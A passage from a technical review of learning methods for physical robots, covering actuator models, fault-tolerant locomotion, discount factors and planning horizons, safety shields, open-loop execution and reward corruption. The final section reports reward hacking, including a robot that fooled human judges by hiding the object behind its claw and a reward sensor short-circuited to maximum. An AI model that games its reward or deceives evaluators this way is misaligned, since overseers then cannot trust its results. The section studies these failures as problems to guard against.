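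The policy in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) kept every motor below its temperature limit during long walks with a 3 kg load. But it also walked conservatively when the motors were cool, which limited it on steep slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), which includes hardware tests, addresses this with a second policy that adjusts the commands of a high-performance policy as the motors heat up.

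### Making simulated motors behave like real ones

A policy learns to work with the real motors' weaknesses if the simulated motors have them too. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, took this approach with ANYmal, whose actuators and software were nearly impossible to model by hand. They trained a network on data from the physical robot to predict the torque each command produces, then used it in the simulator for all 12 joints while the policy learned. The resulting policies transferred to the robot, broke its speed record by 25% and got it back on its feet after falls.

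*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) notes that the method works only on robots with torque sensors. Several newer methods learn from recorded movements instead. They put the simulated robot in a recorded state, replay the recorded commands, and train a network to adjust those commands until the simulated joints move like the real ones.

Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, did this with 6.5 minutes of walking by a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their network receives each joint's position errors and speeds from the last 60 ms and adds a correction to the target angle. The network runs only in the simulator, so the physical robot needs just the finished policy.

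A replayed walk is sensitive to where the feet start. In the team's simulator, raising the robot by 2 mm cut the force on the ground by about half. A correction network would learn to compensate for the missing force as if it were a motor error. The team avoided this by using proprioception to estimate the foot position that gives the right contact force. For the same reason, *QuadVerse* (2026) calibrates the simulated terrain before learning its correction from about 10 minutes of locomotion by a four-legged robot.

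On hardware, the G1 policy trained with the correction used 20% less torque for running than a baseline policy and reached similar speeds. Commanded to run at 3.0 m/s, it averaged 3.13 m/s, while the baseline triggered the motors' overheating protection after a few seconds. When the robot had to pull on an elastic band with a set force, the correction reduced the average error by 43%. After extra training for higher jumps, the corrected policy landed stably, while the baseline failed on landing. Fey and colleagues suggest that the baseline had exploited flaws in the simulated motors.

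A correction to the target angle cannot reproduce every motor error. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) also describes a network that corrects the torque itself 1,000 times a second, so it can represent effects that start and end between two commands. A neural network is not always the best motor model, however. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) found that, in five runs of the robot, a purpose-built model predicted the measured torques more accurately than three types of neural network, which performed poorly on data unlike their training data.

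### Randomised simulation

A motor model describes the robot as it was when the engineers recorded it, but motors wear, and no two robots are identical. Randomising the physics of each simulated robot prepares the policy for these differences. Gravina and colleagues varied the joints' stiffness by up to 20% either way and their dry friction by up to 10%. They also added up to 10 kg to the body or removed up to 5 kg, and shifted its centre of mass by up to 10 cm.

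A policy that cannot tell which robot it controls has to suit all of them, which reduces performance, just as allowing for a bad sensor does. If the staircase cart's brakes could work at anywhere from 60% to 100% of full force, the cart would always have to brake 0.42 m from the edge, and with healthy brakes it would stop 0.17 m short. Fey and colleagues raise the same concern, that policies may make too little use of a robot's hardware. Their baseline trained with more randomised robot properties than the corrected policy did, so their results favour an accurate motor model over wide randomisation, at least on the G1. Random draws also rarely include the most harmful combination of properties, which an attacker would look for.

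Engineers can include outright faults in the randomisation. In *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Pham, Aikins and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated Franka arm to open a drawer with one joint not working. The arm has seven joints, one more than it needs to place its hand at a given position and angle, so the other six can often compensate. The policy succeeded in 98% of trials without a fault and 96% with a permanently broken joint. The reported average of 93.6% includes the trials without a fault.

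The policy had its lowest success rate, 82%, when the joint was dead for the first half of the test and then started working. The joint's sudden return is a more likely cause than its loss in the first half, which Pham and colleagues blame. When the joint stayed dead for the whole test, the policy still succeeded 96% of the time.

Training with faults does not always help. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on simulated bodies with weakened motors. Training with faults raised a humanoid's average score from 8,168 to 11,620 but lowered the score of HalfCheetah, a simple running body, from 3,612 to 3,093.

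### Inferring a hidden fault

A policy could avoid constant caution by adjusting to the fault actually present. Few robots measure motor weakness directly, but recent proprioceptive readings contain evidence of it. If a knee lags behind its target while the other joints follow theirs, its motor is probably weak.

In simulation, the training program has a record of which joint it disabled. Engineers call such data privileged information because the physical robot will not have it. They can give it only to the critic, the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The learning algorithm makes commands more likely if they led to more reward than the critic estimated.

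Suppose half the simulated robots have a dead knee. Healthy robots usually score 100 points and damaged ones 40. A critic without fault data may predict 70 for every robot. If a damaged robot finds a good way to limp and scores 50, that is 20 below the prediction, so the algorithm makes the limp less likely. A critic that receives the fault label predicts 40, so the same limp is 10 above the prediction. Over many trials, the errors of the critic without fault data largely average out, but they make learning noisy. The critic is not needed after training, so the finished robot can work without a fault sensor.

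Gravina and colleagues used this method on Kyon. In each training run, one random joint lost strength at a random moment. The faulty joint's efficiency was 0.25 at first and was lowered towards zero in steps of 0.0125, as long as the robot still followed its speed commands well. The critic received labels marking each joint as healthy or faulty, along with exact speeds, torques and foot contacts. The policy received its last three sets of proprioceptive data. An extra training term pushed the policy's internal summary of these data towards the critic's, which included the fault.

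The policy also sets the rhythm of the robot's steps. A heavy robot has less spare torque than a small one, so it cannot keep itself from falling with a burst of quick steps. After a simulated knee failure, the heavy robot Kyon walked on three legs, and it walked more smoothly than it did with a policy that could not control the rhythm.

In simulation, the robots crossed stepped pyramids with steps of up to 12 cm, and a random joint lost power after 5 seconds. Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle. In a second simulator, which reproduced the real robot's communication software, Kyon climbed 10 cm stairs and walked on 13° ramps with an unpowered joint. In all these tests, the policy received the heights of the ground around each foot.

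The physical Kyon had no system to measure the terrain, so the team set the terrain inputs to zero and tested it only on flat ground. It kept walking after its rear left knee lost power. This shows that the response to a fault can transfer to a heavy robot, but the team reported no success rate for the hardware. The results on stairs and ramps come only from simulation.

Most of the benefit of memory came from adding the second observation, and further observations helped little. The team concludes that changes over a single step are enough to infer the fault. However, the policy does not receive joint speeds directly and can estimate them by comparing two observations, so part of the improvement may come from estimating speeds rather than from inferring the fault better.

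### Giving the policy an explicit fault estimate

Three other methods from 2026 train a separate network to estimate the fault and pass the estimate to the policy. The policy in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) has a shared first stage followed by several "experts", small networks that each specialise in one condition, such as a failed front leg or two failed hind legs. The fault estimate determines which expert the policy uses.

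In simulation on the Go2, this policy matched a single network when the robot had no faults and earned more reward when it did, especially when both hind legs had failed and the robot had to drag its body. Experts with 32 units per layer performed about as well as a single network with 128. But each expert learns only from the robots that have its fault, so the number of simulated robots must grow with the number of faults. The team ran more than 16,000 at once for four conditions. A physical Go2 using the method crossed rocks on three legs and flat ground on its two front legs, but the team reported no success rates.

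When a legged robot with an arm leans to reach an object at its front left, it puts more weight on its front left leg and may fall if that leg is weak. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the probability of a fault in each of the 12 leg joints. In a simulated test, the network found the faulty joint within about 0.05 s. The leg policy uses the estimates to adapt the robot's gait, and another module uses them to limit how far the body leans.

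When a leg joint lost all its torque in simulation, the robot stayed upright in 80.8% of trials on average. The rate fell to 70.3% without the module that limits leaning and to 52.5% when the leg policy received no fault estimate. The team also ran 180 trials on a physical Go2 with an arm, which picked objects up from the floor and placed them on tables.

| Fault in the hardware trials | Stayed upright | Placed the object |
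| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakened joint | 59 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Joint without torque | 55 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Locked joint | 50 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

Training included no locked joints, so the method can cope to some extent with a fault it was not trained for. The team did not test comparison methods on hardware, so only the simulation results show how much the fault estimate contributes.

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) replaces the fault label with a health value from 0 to 1 for each joint, so the policy can still use a weak joint. In simulation, a two-legged Cassie robot with one to eight impaired joints scored 52.1 on flat ground, compared with 16.9 for a policy trained with the same faults but without a health estimate.

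For the legged robots, however, this study multiplies the change in target angle by the health value and does not reduce the torque. A joint with zero health therefore holds its default angle at full strength instead of swinging freely, as an unpowered joint would. The scores may not apply to robots with weak motors.

Only three of the seven studies of faulty actuators covered here used physical robots:

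| Study | Fault information for the running policy | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gravina and colleagues | None, inferred from recent proprioception | Kyon, flat ground only |
| Turrisi and colleagues | Estimated condition, which selects an expert | Go2, demonstration only |
| Zhong and colleagues | Estimated fault probability for each joint | Go2 with an arm, 180 trials |
| Zhang, Wang and Zuo | Estimated health of each joint | None |
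| Castan and Olivarez-Mendez | None in the main version | None |
| Jayasinghe and colleagues | None, corrects deviations from healthy movement | None |
| Pham and colleagues | None | None |

### Is explicit fault detection necessary?

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested whether a policy that can adapt without a fault estimate still needs a separate detector. Their simulated floating robot had to reach a point and stay within 5 cm of it with up to four of its eight thrusters weak, dead or stuck open. Their main policy has a memory but receives no fault data, while its critic receives the exact condition of every thruster.

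| Policy | Success with four failed thrusters |
| --- | --- |
| Trained without failures | 4.8% |
| Trained with failures, memory, ordinary critic | 4.0% at best |
| Trained with failures, no memory, informed critic | 66.4% |
| Trained with failures, memory, informed critic | 70.2% |
| As above, but the policy also receives the exact faults | 82.4% |

The informed critic accounted for most of the improvement, and memory added only about four percentage points. The policy without memory cannot compare past commands with their results, so it has probably learned to steer in a way that tolerates many faults rather than to identify them.

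A robot can thus cope with many faults without a detector, but exact knowledge of the fault would still raise the success rate from 70.2% to 82.4%. The benefit depends on the type of fault. Fault data raised the success rate from 96.2% to 98.8% with four weakened thrusters, and from 52.2% to 80.1% with four dead ones.

A real detector has to estimate the fault, and its estimates contain errors. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained a version that produces a readable estimate of each thruster's condition and passes it to the policy. It scored about 59%, 11 points below the main policy, and they attribute the gap to making the estimate readable. But this version also replaces the main policy's memory with a fixed window of 32 observations. The same design with an untrained estimator, whose output has no readable meaning, scored 64.4%. Training the estimator to be readable therefore accounts for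 only about 5 of the 11 points, and the rest comes from the different design.

The other simulations do not settle the question either. Zhang, Wang and Zuo's comparison policy lacked both a health estimate and an informed critic, so its low score does not show which of the two it needed. Jayasinghe and colleagues tested a policy that explicitly identifies changes in the robot's dynamics. With weakened motors, it scored highest of all methods on HalfCheetah (7,548), but on the humanoid it scored 5,754, below the 8,168 of a frozen policy with no protection.

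One method adds a limited correction to the frozen policy's commands whenever the joints deviate from a recorded healthy movement. It needs no training with faults and scored 7,239 on HalfCheetah and 13,981 on the humanoid. However, it uses the reward to adjust the correction's strength, and a physical robot often cannot measure the reward.

A fault estimate can also have uses besides improving control, such as alerting the operator. An estimator used only for alerts can run alongside the policy without passing anything to it, so it need not reduce the success rate. But it still needs evidence of the fault. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suspect that a thruster stuck open cannot be identified from ordinary motion alone, and that the robot may have to make deliberate test movements.

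## When does a robot fail because it does not look far enough ahead?

A robot with accurate sensors and working motors can still choose a command that helps now but causes a crash ten seconds later. Its discount factor may give the crash too little weight, its planner may not search far enough ahead to reach the crash, or its model of the world may be accurate one second ahead but inaccurate at ten. These causes need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a planner that searches further ahead relies more on distant predictions, which are usually the least accurate.

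### How fast discounting shrinks a reward

Suppose a robot can collect 10 points now or 100 points after k steps. With discount factor γ, the later reward is worth 100 · γᵏ now. The 10 points are the better choice once γᵏ drops below 0.1, which happens when

k > ln 0.1 / ln γ

For γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 21.9, so the robot takes the 10 points once the delay k reaches 22 steps. For γ = 0.99, it takes them once k reaches 230 steps. On a robot that issues 50 commands a second, these delays last only 0.44 s and 4.6 s.

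The same arithmetic applies to harm. If a shortcut earns 10 points but leads to a crash with a 100-point penalty, the best policy under γ = 0.99 takes the shortcut whenever the crash is at least 4.6 s away.

| Discount factor | Steps until 10 points now beat 100 later | At 10 commands a second | At 50 | At 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 22 | 2.2 s | 0.44 s | 0.044 s |
| 0.99 | 230 | 23 s | 4.6 s | 0.46 s |
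| 0.999 | 2,302 | 230 s | 46 s | 4.6 s |

Discounting applies per step, not per second, so designers have to choose the discount factor γ to suit the control rate. If they raise the rate from 50 to 500 commands a second and leave γ at 0.99, the robot looks only a tenth as far ahead in time. To keep the same look-ahead, they need to raise the old factor to the power of the old rate divided by the new one, which here gives 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999.

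A common shorthand for how far ahead a robot looks is the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond this horizon can still affect the robot's choice. In the example, the 100 points still outweigh the alternative at more than twice that distance.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested a similar choice in a toy simulation. A planner that knew the rules exactly could take 4 points at every step or give them up to receive 1,000 points on every sixth step. With the discount factor γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the small reward and collected 792 points in 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, it waited for the larger reward and collected 33,000 points.

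With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the planner switched erratically between waiting for large rewards and taking small ones. An exact planner would have waited, because the first large reward is worth about 31 points at the start and an endless run of small ones only 8. Lamont and colleagues suspect that their search, which samples possible futures instead of checking them all, was too inaccurate. An imperfect search can therefore make a robot more short-sighted than its discount factor alone would.

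They also tried hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. At one setting, the plan at each of the 200 steps was to take the small reward now and start towards the large one at the next step, so the planner never started towards the large one. A constant discount factor cannot cause the planner to keep reversing its plan in this way, which is one reason it is popular.

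Raising the discount factor γ can change which action is best and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch is best for very small and very large values of γ and the right branch is best for those in between. This can happen if, for example, the left branch gives 1 point immediately and 10 more after 20 steps, while the right gives 3 points after two steps. The left branch is then best at γ = 0.5, the right at 0.9 and the left again at 0.99. A designer who tests only two or three values could easily miss the change.

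### When the best discounted plan never reaches the goal

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) proves that discounting can make it optimal to avoid the goal for ever. The paper uses costs, which the robot minimises, instead of rewards. Without discounting, a robot that circles for ever accumulates an infinite cost, so any route to the goal has a lower cost. Discounting makes the cost of the endless loop finite. If one lap takes N steps and has a discounted cost of c, the total is c / (1 − γᴺ), which can be less than the cost of reaching the goal.

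In one example, a robot starts on square 0 of a row of six squares numbered 0 to 5, and the goal is square 5. Each step carries a penalty equal to the number of the robot's current square plus one. Walking to the goal gives a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If the robot instead keeps trying to move backwards from square 0, it stays there and receives a penalty of 1 per step forever.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying put gives a total penalty of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while the walk to the goal gives 11.4 because discounting reduces the larger penalties of its later steps. The best policy is therefore to stay. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 for staying and 14.6 for walking, so the robot goes to the goal. The best policy changes at a γ of about 0.916. A delivery robot could face the same choice if idling uses little energy and the way to the customer leads uphill.

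The theorem shows that for any task with a reachable goal and a possible loop, some combination of costs and discount factor gives the loop a lower total cost than reaching the goal. It does not show how common such combinations are. For any fixed set of positive costs, a discount factor close enough to 1 gives the loop a higher total cost than reaching the goal. Georgiev and colleagues still consider discounting a dangerous heuristic in robotics. They recommend using real quantities such as time or energy as costs and ending the task at the goal, so that costs stop there and their sum stays finite without a discount factor.

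They also examine a robot that repeats its task for ever and minimises its average cost per step, with a bonus each time it reaches the goal and returns to the start. If the bonus is too small, a low-cost loop away from the goal can still have the lowest average cost. If the bonus is too large, a shorter route with higher costs can have the lowest average because the robot collects the bonus more often.

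Setting γ very close to 1 can also hurt training. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) tested the learning algorithm TD3 on a simulated task of limited length and found that performance fell when γ exceeded 0.99. The paper suggests that practical algorithms work only up to some maximum discount factor. Its own method keeps γ lower and learns a substitute reward, designed so that a short-sighted policy still earns a high total of the original reward. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. Lowering the control rate may be a simpler way to make a robot look further ahead, because each step then covers more time.

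### Why a shorter horizon can work better

The robot on the six squares had a perfect model, so looking further ahead could only improve its plan. But *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that when the model comes from data, a plan computed with a shorter horizon can earn more than one computed with the true horizon, even when both are judged over the true horizon.

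A long horizon gives more weight to errors in the model's predictions about the distant future. Suppose a robot has tried a narrow passage three times and made it through each time by luck. In its model, the passage is now reliable and leads to a reward 30 steps away. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that reward keeps 74% of its weight, so the planner heads for the passage. With γ = 0.9, it keeps only 4%, and the planner may choose a nearer, better-tested reward instead. But the lower γ also makes the planner neglect distant rewards that are real.

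Prediction errors also build up from step to step. Suppose a model adds 1 mm of new error at each step, and the robot's dynamics multiply the existing error by 1.2, as they might for a robot balancing on two wheels. The error is 7 mm after five steps and 187 mm after 20. If the dynamics instead multiply the existing error by 0.8, the total never exceeds 5 mm. How far ahead a planner can usefully look therefore depends on the robot and the situation as well as the model's quality.

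*POMRL* (2022) builds on this result using the planning loss, the return a robot gives up by planning with an estimated model and a reduced discount factor. The best effective horizon minimises this loss. With little data, a designer has to balance the harm from ignoring the future against the harm from model errors. As the data grow, model errors shrink and the best horizon lengthens.

Using the same planning horizon in every situation may still be a poor compromise. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that estimates how much model error accumulates around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where that error is large. In the paper's experiments, the method learned much more efficiently than model-free methods and model-based methods without this adjustment.

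None of this is a reason to plan over a short horizon when the model is accurate. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study that case in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, and relate the loss from planning fewer steps ahead to the structure of the rewards and of the transitions between states.

### Plans based on the average future

A model can be as accurate as its training allows and still fail to predict a disaster. Many models learn by minimising the squared error of their predictions, which leads them to predict the average of all possible outcomes. If a robot on thin ice could either get across or fall through, the average matches neither outcome.

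Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, call this the mean trap. In their example, the direct route to a goal crosses ice and takes 10 time units if the ice holds. Half the time the robot falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at 50 units. The direct route therefore averages 30 units (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50), while a detour takes 20.

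Their theorem applies to any planner that knows only the average next state for each command, no matter how long it searches, how often it replans or what cost function it uses. The proof uses two worlds that differ only at the crossing. In the dangerous world, a robot that crosses either reaches the far side or falls. In the safe world, it always lands in the average of those two states, from which it can still reach the goal. The planner receives the same information in both worlds, so it must cross with the same probability in both.

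In the safe world, the detour wastes 10 units. In the dangerous world, the crossing wastes 10 units on average. Whatever the planner does, its expected losses in the two worlds add up to at least 10. In general,

G₁ + G₂ ≥ ⌊ p (L − T) / 2 ⌋

Here G₁ and G₂ are the expected times lost relative to the best policy in the two worlds, p is the probability of a fall, L is the episode length and T is the length of the direct route. The brackets round down. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a direct route longer than the planner's horizon.

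A planner cannot choose correctly in both worlds. It could avoid every fall by always taking the detour, but it would waste time wherever the ice is solid. The exact match between the averages is contrived, so the theorem does not show how often a real robot would have this problem.

### Sampling several futures and branching

Chowdhury and colleagues' planner, CoLaP, replaces the average with eight sampled futures for each plan. It uses a frozen world model, a network that compresses camera images and predicts how the compressed version changes. A small second network learns the spread of outcomes around each prediction from episodes the world model was not trained on. Some of the sampled futures on the ice therefore end in a fall.

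The planner also needs a measure that counts a fall as a large setback. Distance to the goal does not work, because a robot can fall through the ice close to the goal. CoLaP uses a learned estimate of the time still needed, which can differ by direction. Moving from the ice into the water takes one unit of time, but no recorded episode leads back out, so training pushes the estimated time for the return up to a cap of 50 units. A measure that is the same in both directions would count climbing out as being as quick as falling in, so it would add at most one unit for the fall.

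Plans can also branch depending on what the robot learns along the way. In another example, a robot can reach its goal through either of two doors, each 10 units away, but one is locked. A wrong guess adds 8 units, so guessing takes 14 units on average. A 2-unit detour to a switch reveals which door is open and brings the total to 12. A planner that must fix the whole sequence in advance gains nothing from the switch, because it cannot use the information to choose a door.

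CoLaP therefore searches for a main plan and an alternative together. It sorts the sampled futures into two groups by what the robot would observe after one or two units, and each group continues with whichever plan suits it better. The robot carries out the first two units of the main plan and then replans. Branching helps only if the robot can observe something useful before the irreversible outcome, so it does not help when ice breaks without warning.

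CoLaP had the highest average success rate in tests on nine simulated tasks, with 200 episodes per task. It averaged 66.8%, compared with 45.4% for the world model's published planner. CoLaP learned from recorded episodes without rewards, so it is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The tests did not include a physical robot.

Four of the tasks isolate the effect of irreversible outcomes, because an ordinary planner solves at least 99.5% of them when the hazard is switched off:

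| Planner | Average success on the four tasks |
| --- | --- |
| One predicted future, distance to the goal | 55.4% |
| Eight sampled futures, distance to the goal | 61.9% |
| One predicted future, time to the goal | 67.9% |
| Eight sampled futures, time to the goal | 88.9% |
| As above, with branching | 91.4% |

Sampling and the time estimate achieve far more together than either does alone, because a planner has to both predict the fall and penalize it heavily. A larger search was a poor substitute. A planner that predicted only one future improved by 10 percentage points on one task and hardly at all on the other three when it searched 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans.

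Branching added little on these four tasks because nothing signalled the hazards in advance. In the task with the locked door, it raised success from 59% to 71%. With the true simulator in place of the learned model, branching raised success from 59% to 87%, and the robot, which never visited the switch without branching, did so in 73.5% of episodes. Errors in the learned model thus seem to remove much of the benefit of branching.

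CoLaP did poorly at moving objects. It succeeded in 13.5% of episodes when the robot had to push a block around a pit. The safe route first leads away from the goal, and a plan of five units is too short to complete it. The published planner, which pushed the block straight across the pit, succeeded in 37.5% of episodes. When a robot arm had to carry a cube past a hole, CoLaP succeeded in 0.5% of episodes, because the compressed image hardly changed when the cube moved.

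### Estimating the value beyond the end of a plan

A planner can look beyond its last step without searching further if it adds an estimate of what will follow. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned value function Q for this purpose. Their planner chooses the commands a₀, …, aₙ that maximise

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

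The last term is an estimate of all the reward after step n. With this term, even the staircase cart's controller that predicted only 0.2 s ahead could have braked in time, if the estimate was low for positions where the cart could no longer stop before the edge.

If Q is wrong by at most ε, the model is exact and the search finds the best plan, then taking the first command of an n-step plan loses at most 2εγⁿ in return. This bound shrinks exponentially with n, but slowly if γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, halving it takes 69 extra steps, each of which multiplies the number of possible plans. Halving the error in Q also halves the bound, so improving the estimate can help far more than searching deeper.

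The estimate has to include dangers beyond the end of the plan. CoLaP adds a learned estimate of the time from the end of each plan to the goal, but it uses the shortest time found in the data, including times from lucky crossings. A patch of ice beyond the end of the plan therefore adds little to the estimate until the robot gets closer.

Most planners also replan before they finish a plan. Each new plan starts from a fresh observation, which removes the accumulated prediction errors. But replanning cannot undo a fall, and if the new plan fails to account for the same thing as the old one, the robot repeats the mistake. On the four ice-like tasks, CoLaP's most basic version replanned after two units and succeeded in 55.4% of episodes. The published planner replanned after five and succeeded in 57.9%, though the two also differed slightly in their search settings.

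### Allowing only commands that leave a way out

A shield is a program that checks each command before the robot carries it out and replaces dangerous ones. It acts earlier than an alarm that stops the robot once something looks wrong. Banerjee and colleagues build on a version called model predictive shielding, which needs a backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible. A state is recoverable if a simulation of the backup policy from that state ends safely, for example with the robot at rest.

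At each step, the shield predicts the state that the learned policy's command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. A robot that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, because each permitted command leads to one and the backup policy never leaves them. This guarantee only requires the shield to simulate one command and the backup manoeuvre that might follow, not to predict what the learned policy will do later.

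Braking, however, does not complete the robot's task. A robot heading for a goal behind an obstacle may stop, start towards the obstacle again and stop again. Banerjee and colleagues replace the backup command with the first step of a short plan. The planner maximises the formula above but considers only plans that pass through recoverable states. If it finds none, the robot uses the backup policy. During training, the learned policy receives a large penalty whenever it triggers the shield, so it gradually learns not to.

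The team compared the two shields on 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. On those eight, the new shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average and the old one about 90 times. In one of these tasks, the goal lay behind two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening. The robot with the new shield scored 13.0, and the robot with the old one scored −0.9 because it usually failed to get past the first wall.

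Three learning methods that had no shield and only penalised or limited collisions during training had negative average returns on all eight tasks. Their policies soon learned to avoid both the obstacles and the goal. A penalty large enough to deter collisions can therefore also deter the robot from doing its job, whereas with a shield, a separate program decides what is too dangerous.

The team also varied the planner's horizon on the task with the thick rotating walls. The robot earned much less reward and triggered the shield more often with a horizon of 1 than with a horizon of 5. It reached good performance sooner with a horizon of 9 than with 5, but eventually performed equally well with both. This fits the bound on the loss. Extra planning steps help early in training, when the value estimate is poor, and become unnecessary as the estimate improves. The comparison covers only one task,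 and the best horizon could differ on others.

The guarantee depends on a perfect model without randomness. If the brakes have lost 40% of their force and the simulation of the backup policy assumes full braking force, the shield will let through commands that leave the robot no way to stop. A wrong distance reading can have the same effect. A shield for a physical robot therefore needs a margin for sensor and motor errors.

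Speed is another obstacle. When the shield intervened, planning took 0.4 s per step on average, which is 20 control cycles at 50 commands a second. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce this time considerably, but the computation needed for a thorough search still grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Long sequences of commands without feedback

A robot can also carry out a sequence of commands without checking new observations. This keeps it moving while the network computes, but it cannot react until the sequence ends. Some recent systems run this way for 0.5 to 1 s at a time, long enough for a robot moving at 1 m/s to travel 0.5 to 1 m.

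Policies that imitate human demonstrations often succeed more when they carry out a medium-length sequence of actions before checking their observations again than when they check at every step. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the main reason is the policy's short memory, rather than the usual explanation that each new decision adds a small error. A person who pauses before inserting a part knows how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that receives only the last two observations has no record of this. If it decides again at every step, it may pause forever, whereas a long sequence of actions continues past the pause.

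To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, using demonstrations from either humans or automatic demonstrators that acted only on what the policy could also observe. For a block-pushing task, the automatic demonstrator was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. With human demonstrators, medium-length sequences of commands worked best. With automatic demonstrators, the best policies used a new observation after every command. In a furniture-assembly task, adding hidden pauses and repeated movements to the automatic demonstrator made longer sequences useful again.

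Accumulated errors mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even a policy that imitated the fully observable demonstrator did best with sequences of four commands. With 200 or more demonstrations, this effect was small.

A longer memory removed the need for long sequences. The team confirmed this on two physical tasks for two-armed robots, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag:

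| Observations in memory | Commands between checks | One pill | Paper slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The longer sequences did better on both tasks with two observations in memory, but the shorter ones did better with eight. The best long-memory policy beat the best short-memory one by four successes in 40 trials, so its advantage is less certain. More memory did not always help, probably because longer histories require more training data. With 12 observations, the policies that checked after every two commands succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on each task.

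These policies learned by imitation. A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not copy a person's hidden pauses, so it does not have this reason to commit to long sequences of actions. Zeng and colleagues note that the best robot policies trained by reinforcement learning already replan as fast as they can.

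## How does the reward signal go wrong on a physical robot?

A robot can learn the wrong task because its reward is wrong, even if its sensors are accurate, its motors follow commands and it looks far enough ahead. A simulator records the exact position of every object, but a robot that learns on hardware has no such record, so its designers need another way to score each attempt.

### Where the reward comes from

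Designers have five main sources, and many robots combine several of them.

| Source | Example | Typical weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument | A sensor that measures how far a drawer is open | Covers one quantity and can break |
| Hand-written formula | Forward speed minus energy used | Omits whatever the designer forgot |
| Success classifier | A network that recognises a finished task in camera images | Makes mistakes on images unlike its training data |
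| General visual reward model | A network that scores a video against a written instruction | May miss details of the instruction |
| Person | An operator who presses a button when the part is in place | Slow and expensive |

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour and finds that the easier to obtain, earlier and more frequent a score is, the less a high score shows about whether the robot did its task. A person's judgement is the closest to what the designers want, but nobody can score every moment of thousands of attempts. Designers therefore often use human judgements to train a less laborious substitute. In reward sketching, for example, an annotator watches a recorded attempt and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show the progress at each moment. A model trained on a small set of these curves then scores a much larger collection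 of recordings.

Rewards that come from people can also be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an anecdote about a robot trained to grasp objects using the judgements of people who watched it through a camera. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

Language models can now write reward formulas, but code that runs may still reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked several systems to turn a written task into a complete simulated training program. Claude Code, a programming agent running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried ten times to set up a walking task for a humanoid. Nine programs ran, but none produced a policy that walked as required. Across the systems tested, typical faults included rewards that did not match the task and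 secondary terms large enough to outweigh the main one. The team's own system, which checks each part of the task description before writing any code, produced a successful walking policy in four of ten attempts.

### Four kinds of reward corruption

A reward is misspecified when it works exactly as written but describes the wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing video game in which a learning program earned points for hitting targets. It circled in a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets while losing every race. In a milder version of this problem, some simulated robots pass a benchmark's test for success while breaking a safety rule that the test omits. Wan and colleagues report that benchmarks that check safety separately consistently show that policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

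A faulty reward sensor can corrupt a reward even if the formula is right. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that steps into the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Their model describes this with a corruption function C, which can differ from state to state:

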